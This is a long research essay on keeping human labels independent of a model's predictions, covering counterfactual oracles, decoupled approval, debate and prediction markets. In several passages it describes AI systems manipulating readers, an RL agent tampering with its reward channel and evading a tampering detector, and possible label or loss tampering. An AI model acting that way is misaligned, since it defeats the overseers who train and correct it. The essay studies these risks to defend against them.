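Because the films were selected at random and the model made its predictions before anyone knew the selection, its error rate on them is a fair estimate of its error rate on the others. Suppose readers label 500 of 10,000 films and disagree with the model on 20 of them, or 4%. The standard error is 0.9 percentage points, so readers would probably disagree with between 2% and 6% of the other 9,500 predictions. As Christiano argues on Arbital, if the learner can't predict which cases will be drawn, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the cases it meets in use.

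The selection of cases for blind reading has to be unpredictable. If blind readings always happened on Monday mornings, a model with access to the time could learn to match the readers on Mondays, and no label would correct what it did during the rest of the week. Christiano doubts that anyone will need a cryptographic random number generator, but thinks it is useful to know that such a strict version exists and takes fairly few resources.

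Even a perfectly random sample gives little information about rare errors. If the 500 blind readings reveal no dangerous mistakes, the rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, or 57 of the remaining films.

Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* also describes a version for models too weak to imitate people well. A second AI tries to tell the person's work from the model's. The person tries to do the task in a way that could pass for the model's work, without seeing what the model did on that task. This makes the person easier to imitate but somewhat less independent. It might suit an explanatory document, which people can write well in many ways, but a radiologist shouldn't adjust a diagnosis to match the model's habits.

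### What a 5% blind share achieves

Suppose readers defer fully on 95% of films and label the other 5% blind. If the developer trains on all the labels equally, the earlier recursion applies with d = 0.95:

m(t+1) = 0.05h + 0.95·m(t).

Each round removes only 5% of the remaining error. Since 0.95⁴⁵ is about 0.1, removing 90% of the initial error takes about 45 rounds, or nearly four years of monthly retraining.

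Training on the blind labels alone makes h the target immediately, but with more sampling noise. With 1,000 films of this kind per round, 50 get a blind label, and at h = 0.5 the share of positives among them has a standard error of 0.07. The noise falls if the developer keeps the blind labels from earlier rounds. The table starts from the same error of 0.4 as before.

| Rounds | Error left when training on all labels equally | Standard error when training on all blind labels so far |
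|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 45 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Throwing away 95% of the labels is clearly better when the error is this large, but it may not be when the error is small. If the first model were off by only 0.02, a replacement fitted to 50 blind labels would probably be worse, and collecting enough blind labels to reduce the noise to 0.02 would take about 13 rounds.

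Blind labels also help less when readers already check some films. At d = 0.9, ordinary retraining removes 90% of the error in 22 rounds, and making 5% of the labels blind reduces this to 15 rounds.

Under selective deference, mixing blind labels with the others can still leave the wrong mark with the higher reward. In the earlier example, readers deferred to negative marks, so the wrong mark earned 0.92 and the right one 0.84. On blind films the rewards are 0.20 and 0.80. If 5% of films are blind and the developer averages all the rewards, the wrong mark still earns more, 0.884 against 0.838. The blind share would have to exceed about 12% for the right mark to earn more. If the developer rewards the model only on the blind films, the right mark earns more whatever their share, given enough films.

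Even when the mark is hidden, readers are still influenced by the thousands of marks they saw earlier. Suppose their own judgement moves a tenth of the way towards the model's each round (k = 0.1 in the earlier formula). Training on all labels equally then makes two thirds of the first model's error permanent. Training only on blind labels reduces the permanent share to one eleventh, because the model approaches the readers' judgement before that judgement has moved far towards the model's.

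### Answers that nobody reads

A similar idea came out of work on *oracles*, AI systems that do nothing except answer questions. An oracle's forecast can change the outcome, and a very capable oracle might choose its answers to manipulate whoever reads them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle* to remove the incentive. With a small probability, a random event "erases" the answer, so that no person ever sees it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is

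R = I·S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer was erased and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. Persuading readers earns nothing, because there are no readers in the cases that pay. The best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a causal diagram in which the real world's response has no path to the reward.

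Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A published forecast was partly self-confirming, since the company then earned 70% of the profit it would have made with no forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network forecast 6. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For the company above, a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but nothing in the training pushed the network towards it.

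Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer computed as if nobody will read it describes a situation that no longer holds once somebody does. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range instead. In simple cases, the range runs from the outcome with no forecast to the forecast that would come true if published, which is 6 to 10.5 for the company above. The objection is a good one for profits and bank runs, but it doesn't apply to the X-ray clinic, which wants to know what someone reading the X-ray would say without the mark.

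Armstrong (2019), prompted by a question from Christiano, concluded in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that an ordinary sequence predictor could do the oracle's job without a reward. Wei Dai then put the idea in machine-learning terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. An "erased" case is one randomly selected for training. The system's output stays hidden until the case has been labelled by someone, who may study the question as much as they like. A program then measures the distance between the output and the label. Training continues for as long as the system is in use. Dai regards counterfactual oversight as the special case in which the system predicts what a person would do.

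### Two objections

Hiding one model's answer is not enough if people can see another's. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world that the second had influenced. A commenter on Dai's post extended the point to separate groups that each run their own oracle. Suppose two hospitals' systems each hide 5% of their answers, independently and at random, and everybody reads both systems. Both answers are hidden in only 0.25% of cases. Each system learns from the 5% of cases where its own answer is hidden, but in 95% of those people have seen the other system's answer, so the two could in time learn from each other instead of from people.

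The commenter proposed that everyone use the same random draw, which would hide both answers in the same 5% of cases. A clinic can do this for all the software it runs, including any worklist that puts suspected positives at the top, but nobody could enforce it across a stock market. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a related reason for pessimism about asking a powerful model to predict as if nobody would read its predictions. The model might still predict that people will read other models' predictions of its output.

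Alex Turner replied to Dai that a capable enough system might find a way to influence the label, or the physical computer that calculates the loss, instead of predicting well. Dai answered that a system has much less to exploit when a simple distance measure compares its stored output with an independent label than when people write the labels after reading the output. Another commenter pointed out that gradient descent, the usual training method, would not reinforce such tampering.

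That doesn't fully solve the problem, because training might still produce a system whose goal is a low recorded loss. As long as it had no chance to tamper, it would behave exactly like a system that just predicts well, so test results would not reveal the difference. Dai came to think this problem was harder than it had first seemed, and added a note to the post about a change of mind on whether the design rules out reward hacking. The danger is remote for software that can only mark X-rays, but when an agent can run commands on the machine where its labels are stored, keeping them independent is partly a matter of computer security.

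### Asking for an answer before showing the prediction

Under counterfactual oversight, a patient whose film must be read immediately might not get the model's help. The clinic can avoid this by having readers answer before they see the model's prediction and revise afterwards, a procedure it could also use to measure deference. The first answer is a blind label for training, and the final one goes into the patient's record.

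*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this design with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The company already used the same AI tool to help radiologists label new training data, so the tool could influence those labels. Each participant looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers.

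Participants who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the findings it had flagged, against 65% for those who answered before seeing it. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), but a comparison at the AI's flagging threshold supports it. The AI flagged any finding that it scored at 60% or higher. At that threshold, the estimated chance that a participant reported the finding jumped by 24 percentage points in the group that saw the flags immediately and by 11 in the other group. Seeing the flags led the second group to add only 47 findings, about 4% of those flagged, so much of their jump probably came from what they saw in the X-rays.

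The eight participants who answered first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. This is excellent for training data, because even their final answers were nearly independent of the AI. It is less good for the dogs, because the participants ignored a lot of correct advice. The AI was right on 94% of findings and the participants on 90–91%. The extra step added no measurable time, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. However, the group that answered first found the AI less useful, and a busy hospital may not keep a step that its doctors dislike.

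Answering before seeing the model's prediction protects a label from that prediction, but not from the predictions the person saw on earlier cases. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered first, and their initial answers still drifted towards the network's. Having people answer first on a random few cases wouldn't prevent this either, if they see the model's answers on all the rest.

The developer should keep the revised answers too, because they may contain information that the first ones lack. When Rosbach and colleagues compared pathologists' unaided and assisted estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 in the assisted estimate when it was closer to the truth than the unaided one, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of that gap would appear even if the pathologists took a second look without the AI. But if experts can partly tell good advice from bad, a revision toward the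 model's answer is evidence that the model was right.

*Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026) found that 22 of 36 labelling systems displayed neither existing labels nor predictions. It recommends always showing the model's prediction and confidence, so that annotators can concentrate on disagreements and uncertain cases. The software can provide much of this benefit by using the model's uncertainty to choose which films people label, while hiding the prediction until they have labelled them. These films are harder than average, so the developer still needs a random sample to estimate the model's error rate.

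### Asking about a different action

In reinforcement learning, a model's behaviour can affect the scores it receives. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action the agent takes from the action that is scored. At each step the agent takes one action and independently draws a second, the *query*, from the same policy. A supervisor scores the query, and training changes only the query's probability.

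Suppose the action taken corrupts the feedback by adding an amount *c* to every score. If δ(k) is the supervisor's true approval of query *k*, the average update is

E[(δ(k) + c)·∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k)·∇log π(k)].

Here ∇log π(k) is the direction that makes k more likely. It averages to zero over the queries, and c doesn't depend on which query was drawn, so c drops out. If the agent were scored on the action it took instead, actions with a large c would look good and become more common.

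In the experiment, an agent collected apples in a simulated building. The program stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. Standard reinforcement learning led to tampering in 78% of episodes and almost no apples. Scoring each action without counting later rewards cut tampering to 18% with one learning algorithm and 26% with another. Decoupling reduced these figures to 6% and 12%, and the agents collected slightly more apples. An agent that could not alter its rewards also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so accidents alone would cause roughly that much. Training a detector to penalise tampering did not work, because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time.

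The supervisor was a pre-trained network, and training took about 100 million steps, so the study doesn't show how people would respond. People would also find the questions harder, since they would have to imagine the results of an action the agent never took.

The proof assumes that the corruption is the same for every query. Uesato and colleagues doubt that this holds in many real settings, and deference is a clear exception. Suppose a reader has seen the clinic's mark and must say whether a separately drawn mark is right. A reader who defers approves the second mark only if it matches the first. If the model shows mark k with probability π(k), the expected reward is

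R(k) = d·π(k) + (1 − d)·P(h = k).

Decoupling makes matters worse for the patient who has the disease if 80% of readers can see it, d = 0.9, and the model currently marks such films positive 30% of the time. The expected reward is then 0.27 + 0.08 = 0.35 for "positive" and 0.63 + 0.02 = 0.65 for "negative", because decoupling favours the mark the model already shows more often. An ordinary agreement reward would still favour "positive", by 0.98 to 0.92. Decoupling should help when the model's behaviour raises every rating equally, for instance by putting the rater in a good mood. To deal with deference, the clinic has to get the reader's answer before showing any mark.

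### Combining a few expert labels with many predictions

If it is too expensive for experts to label every case, the developer can accept the model's own labels where the model is reliable. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) shows how to do this with a guarantee on the error. The model gives every case a label and an uncertainty score, and experts label a small random sample. For each possible uncertainty cut-off, the method uses this sample to calculate an upper bound on the error from accepting all the model's labels below the cut-off. It then picks the highest cut-off whose bound is within a chosen limit, and experts label every case above it.

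If the error limit is set at 5%, there is a 95% probability that at most 5% of the labels in the finished dataset are wrong. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model saves little work. GPT-4o was wrong about the political leaning of 38% of news articles, and the method saved only 14% of the expert labels. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an older image classifier with a 22% error rate saved 60%. Good uncertainty scores matter just as much. When Candès and colleagues trained a program to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article and to re-estimate the uncertainty, the saving on news articles rose from 14% to 42%.

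The limit applies to all the labels together, which matters for anyone who plans to retrain on such a dataset. In the news example with GPT-4o alone, as much as 4.1% of the dataset was labeled wrong, and all of those errors came from the 14% of labels that the model supplied. Nearly a third of the model's labels could therefore be wrong, and the model would have been confident in those wrong labels.

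The guarantee also no longer holds if the experts see the predictions. In another test, GPT-4o mislabeled the stance of 25% of headlines about global warming. If the experts had deferred to it in 80% of cases, they would have corrected only a fifth of those errors, and the measured error rate would have been just under 5%. With a large enough sample, the method would have accepted every label GPT-4o produced.

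Later methods keep the random sample. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a slower, more accurate reasoning model between the cheap model and the human experts. On a set of maths problems, this cut the cost by 79% compared with using experts alone, with an error rate below 5%. *HyPAC* treats the human labels as the truth.

Both methods assume that the sample resembles the cases still to come. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) drops that assumption for pathologists who label cells while moving across a slide, where the mix of cells can change abruptly. For each cell, the model lists the types it considers plausible. If the list has at most one entry, the software accepts the model's label. After the model has made its lists for a batch, the software randomly picks 10% of the cells for an expert to label. If the expert's labels are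 missing from the lists too often, the lists get longer and the software accepts fewer labels.

This is the same order of events as in counterfactual oversight, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it controls the long-run error on the unreviewed cells however the data change. With an error target of 10%, up to 70% of cells needed no expert review. As before, the target covers all unreviewed cells, so if 70% of cells skip review, about 13% of the accepted labels could be wrong without exceeding the target, although the measured error stayed below it. In the main experiments, the expert's labels were replaced by labels derived from gene activity, which did not depend on the model's predictions. A pathologist who saw the model's suggestion first might find too few errors, and the software would then accept too many labels.

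### Independent labels can still be wrong

All these methods treat the independent label as the target, but that label may be wrong. For the dog X-rays, 10 to 13 radiologists had read each image independently, and the reference standard counted a finding as present if at least half of them reported it. Their agreement had a kappa of only 0.44, partly because Fogliato and colleagues had picked images on which radiologists disagreed. When a single blind label on such an image disagrees with the model, it is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

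Collecting more labels helps only where most readers are right. If each reader has an 80% chance of recognising a disease on a given film, a majority of three independent readers is right 90% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time, and adding more readers lowers that further. A model trained on those blind labels would learn the common mistake faster than one trained on assisted labels, because readers' deference to its current predictions would not slow the change. In the emissions task, hiding the AI's figure would not have taught people the accounting rule that most of them seemed to misunderstand. On tasks that people can't judge at all without help, a blind label may be little better than a guess.

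## What if people cannot judge without the model's help?

Some questions are too hard for the people available to label them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave non-specialists two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. People working alone were right 55% of the time, and a language model was right 75%. Labels copied from the model would be right more often than labels people gave without seeing its answers, but the model could learn nothing from the copied labels.

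Comparing labels made with and without a model's help does not show which to trust. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers looked for scenes in AI-made video ads that showed the product wrongly. One reviewer went through the same 60 ads both with an AI's findings on screen and with them hidden. With the findings hidden, the reviewer marked 25% of scenes as wrong in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20, while the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings shown, the share of scenes marked wrong stayed between 50% and 61%. The reviewer may have lost concentration without the AI's help or accepted too many of its findings with it. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no labels for this round from people who had never seen the findings.

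An assisted label helps training only if people accept the model's right answers more often than its wrong ones. To do that, they need information that the answer doesn't contain.

### Building an answer from smaller ones

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification* for tasks that nobody can judge directly. A person answers a hard question by asking copies of the model smaller questions and combining the answers. The developer then trains the model to predict the person's final answer. The improved model answers the smaller questions better, so the person can answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

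In one of the paper's test tasks, a rule sends each of 64 positions to another position, and the task is to find where a position ends up after applying the rule several times. Suppose the model is right about two steps 95% of the time but can only guess about four, so it gets 1 in 64 right. To find where position 3 goes after four steps, a person asks where it goes after two, gets the reply "40", and then asks where position 40 goes after two. The replies are both right about 90% of the time, so the second reply gives the model a training target that is about 90% accurate on a question it could only guess at.

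If the person instead asks the model the four-step question and copies the reply, the target is the model's own output, which is right 1.6% of the time. Training on it changes nothing on average, which is the fixed point at d = 1 again. If the person copies on 80% of questions and breaks the rest into steps, the targets are 19% accurate in the first round. If each new model is as accurate as its targets, accuracy reaches 61% after five rounds and continues towards 90%.

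Asking the model the original question does no harm if the person checks the reply. Another of the tasks is to find the first step on the shortest route between two points in a network. The procedure queries the model with this same question, then gets a second candidate by querying it again or by picking a random neighbour of the starting point. It tests whether each candidate is connected to the start. If both are, it queries the model about which is closer to the destination and keeps that one. Christiano and colleagues call the connection test a primitive question, which always gets a correct answer from outside the model, so a bad reply can still lead to a better target.

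On all five tasks, the method learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to break down a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

Small errors can grow when each answer depends on several others. If the model is right on two steps 95% of the time and copies its targets perfectly, it will be right on four steps 90% of the time, eight steps 81% of the time, and 32 steps 44% of the time. If it started at 99%, it would be right on 32 steps 85% of the time.

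No people took part in these experiments. A fixed program broke the questions into parts, so the results don't show whether a person would do the same or would ask the model for the whole answer. The paper's example of a realistic task is choosing between two designs for a transit system. Copies of the model could estimate costs, passenger numbers and risks, and a person would decide how much each should count. That decision adds new information because it depends on what the person values.

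The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues think a 10% improvement would be enough. But the assumption fails if the person just repeats a copy's overall verdict, and it may fail if the copies share a mistake. If every copy underestimates construction costs, adding up their estimates won't reveal the error.

### Dividing the cases between people and the model

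People may be better than a model on some cases even if they are worse overall. *Human-AI Complementarity*, from Google DeepMind, tested this by having raters judge whether 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers were accurate. An AI rater searched the web and gave up to 50 verdicts on each sentence. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that matched it. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, individual human raters on 75.1%, and a majority vote of the human raters on 80.6%.

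On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried several ways of helping the raters with the AI's own work, including showing them its verdict with its reasoning, its verdict with its confidence, and its web searches with quoted evidence but no verdict. Raters who saw the verdict with evidence and reasoning were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, but the over-reliance described earlier roughly cancelled out this gain. Searches and quotations alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not lower it where the AI was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help).

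With this kind of help, the majority vote on the 280 sentences was right 84.5% of the time, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because earlier participants could rate again. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% at first. In that round, the quotations no longer improved accuracy, and showing the verdict with reasoning and confidence significantly reduced it.

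When the AI shows a rater evidence without a verdict, the rater still has to draw the conclusion, so the label isn't just a copy of the AI's verdict. But the AI chose which quotations to show. Nobody trained the AI on the ratings in this experiment, but if a developer did, it could learn to select quotations that support its answer, much as the question-answering model in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to present more convincing evidence for wrong answers.

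As with the labels from the method of Candès and colleagues, most of the errors left in these labels are the model's own confident ones, which is a drawback for retraining. The published percentages imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, of which 111 were among the 280 that people rated. The other 125 kept the AI's wrong label, and they make up about three quarters of the errors in the final labels. A random sample of the confident cases would also need human labels, and people were less accurate than the AI on those cases.

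### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could do better than copying a model they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to a language model about each one, and could then change their answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's initial answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by always copying the model's initial answers.

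Their labels contained some information about the model's errors. Participants gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, so they agreed with its wrong answers 62.5% of the time. The overall accuracy implies that they agreed with its right answers about 82% of the time. The difference between these two rates, roughly 0.20, corresponds to the quantity J from the theory of unreliable checkers, so a reward based on these labels would weakly favour correct answers. Blind labels with 55% accuracy on both kinds of question would have a difference of only 0.10.

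Some of this information came from the model. In 20 of the 72 conversations, it supported the right answer despite having given the wrong one earlier. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions or pieced together the answer from what it told them. These methods work on an inconsistent model but would probably fail on one that made the same mistake however people phrased the question.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's initial answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Overall, their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the study found no significant benefit.

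The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written for them to research when checking its answer. This group scored 73% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 again scored 75%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-specialist.

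Doing their own research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and verifying those may have made people more confident in its conclusion. This differs from deference because the participants checked the answer.

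Ten more people answered the same questions by searching the web without any AI. They also averaged 73%, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that blind labels can be worth collecting on hard questions if people have time and good sources. Non-specialists who scored 55% from memory might not need the model's answer if they can look things up.

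In earlier, more encouraging work, Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people talking to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. The participants may have relied on their own knowledge where they had it and copied the model's answers elsewhere. If so, their knowledge would add new information, but this contribution would shrink as models came to cover everything the participants knew.

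*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person checking one model's answer through a series of tests. Its guarantees depend on how often a test passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the test incorrectly. If these rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one test at most 30% of the time and three independent tests at most 2.7% of the time. Confirmation bias undermines this independence, because someone who wrongly accepts the first result may read the next two more generously.

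### Critics and debates

If the assistance includes a case against the model's answer, people can't accept everything they read. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics. They arranged the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic.

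Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single copy that argued for one answer had no clear effect (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The researchers assigned the single copy the wrong answer half the time, so anyone who always agreed with it would have scored 50%. Someone who copied a model that is right on 75% of questions would score 75%. The study therefore shows that debate can correct false beliefs, but not that it leads to higher accuracy than copying a good model.

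Combining people's votes after the debate, with more weight on confident votes, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. A developer who uses several judges should therefore record each judge's vote before the judges talk to each other.

AI judges benefited less consistently. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its simpler setup, a strong model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct.

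Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge had to verify the critique. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges, which were also models, deferred to its opinion and did far less checking of their own. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

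The critic has to find the flaw, and the judge has to be able to confirm it. An input that makes a program fail meets both conditions, because anyone can run the program on it. A dispute over which of two legal readings is more natural may not meet them. Elasky and colleagues have not tested whether their result carries over to such questions.

The debaters may also adapt to the judge if the developer trains them on its verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training led to less reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward for unwanted behaviour, than standard training on an AI judge's ratings. However, Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

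### A separate assistant

The critic or adviser can be a different model that the developer does not train on the resulting labels. If a person copies its judgement, the label still gives the model being trained new information, because the judgement is not that model's own. This corrects errors only in cases where the helper is right and the model being trained is wrong.

Suppose the model and the assistant are each right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 10 questions and they agree on 820, so only 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they share 60 errors, they agree on 920 questions, and 6.5% of those answers are wrong. The assistant now catches 40 of the model's 100 errors instead of 90, even though the higher rate of agreement looks better.

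Real models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. This happened more often when the models had the same developer or base architecture, and when both were accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that harder questions explained only a little of this. A better assistant may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

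Choosing a different kind of system may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models that grade work against a list of criteria. The two kinds of model made correlated errors too, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of this overlap could reflect disagreement among the human raters who set the standard, but the researchers could not separate the causes.

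Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) pairs each claim with its logical opposite, so that exactly one is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. This test catches inconsistent models, but it misses cases where both models accept the same false claim and reject its opposite. For those cases, the researchers trained a detector on both models' internal activity to rank the claims the models agree on by how likely both are to be wrong. A developer could use this ranking to decide which agreed answers to send to an expert.

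Not training the assistant keeps it from learning to favour answers that people accept, but the model under training can still learn which errors the assistant misses. If people rely on the assistant, those errors earn as much reward as right answers, so the assistant's blind spots become a form of selective deference.

### Outcomes that arrive later

Sometimes later events settle the question, so nobody has to judge. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested AI systems on prediction-market questions for this reason. Each question had a yes-or-no answer that would be determined on a known future date and did not depend on any rater. In the clinic, a biopsy or a scan a year later can show whether an X-ray was read correctly.

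Such a label is independent as long as the prediction affects neither the outcome nor who gets a follow-up. The earlier example of the patient who received palliative care because of a wrong prediction violates the first condition. The second is easier to overlook. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the model flags 80 of them along with 45 healthy people. If the clinic biopsies only those 125 people, it will discover the 45 false alarms but none of the 20 missed patients, so the model will appear to have found every case.

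If a clinic followed up a random 5% of the 875 negative cases, it would test about 44 people, and on average one of them would have the disease. It would need many months of these tests to learn much about what the model misses. The clinic could not justify an invasive biopsy on people who are probably healthy, but repeat scans or a search of later hospital records would be more acceptable.

Outcomes can also arrive too late. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a transit system, where each new result would take ten years. By then the developer would have replaced the model many times. The model can also influence the person who records the outcome. If the pathologist who examines a biopsy has seen the model's mark on the referral form, the pathologist's label is not independent of the model.

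### Self-resolving prediction markets

When no outcome will ever settle a question, a better-informed person's opinion might be used instead. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that pays people according to how close their forecasts are to the last participant's forecast, whereas an ordinary prediction market pays according to how close they are to what happened.

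Participants arrive one at a time. Each has some private information, sees all the earlier forecasts and reports a probability. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. If the previous forecast was p, a participant's own was q and the final one was r, the participant receives

r·ln(q/p) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This payment is positive if the participant moved the forecast closer to its final value and zero if they repeated the previous forecast. The last few participants (*k* of them) get a flat fee instead, because they could otherwise profit by misleading the final participant, who sees their reports and has little later information to weigh against them.

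Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that participants are rational and indifferent to risk, and that they agree on how likely each answer is before receiving any private information. It also assumes that every participant has at least a minimum amount of private information, and that, given the true answer, each participant's information is independent of the others'.

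The number k depends mostly on how informative each person is. Suppose each participant's private information is a yes-or-no impression that is right 80% of the time. By the paper's bound, 21 later participants are enough to keep the final forecast someone expects within one percentage point of their honest belief, whatever they report. If the impressions are right only 60% of the time, the bound requires 149. The market therefore needs the most participants for questions that people find hard. It might be worthwhile for a few important questions, but not for every X-ray.

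The final forecast can stand in for the truth because the last participant has information that earlier ones lacked. This substitution fails if everyone consults the same AI model. Suppose the right answer is "no" and the current forecast gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. The model puts that probability at 0.9, while a participant with good private evidence puts it at 0.3. The table shows what the participant would earn for each of three possible reports.

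| Participant's report | Final forecast is 0.2, from independent evidence | Final forecast is 0.9, copied from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (honest belief) | 0.17 | −0.43 |
| 0.5 (repeats the last forecast) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 (copies the model) | −1.17 | 0.37 |

In the last column, the market pays people to copy the model and penalises the one person who knows better. If everyone repeats the same forecast, they all earn nothing, so they have little reason to agree without thinking. But the first person to introduce the model's answer still profits if the final participant adopts it.

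The proof also leaves out the effort of gathering information. Someone who has to read for an hour to form an opinion may prefer to repeat the last forecast, which takes no effort. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the market with people, and they report that experiments with related schemes have had mixed results.

They suggest that an organiser with k trusted people could place them at the end. For labelling, these could be specialists who have not seen the model's answer and have time to research the question. Their judgement would then determine what everyone else earns, so the market would still depend on finding some people who can judge without the model.
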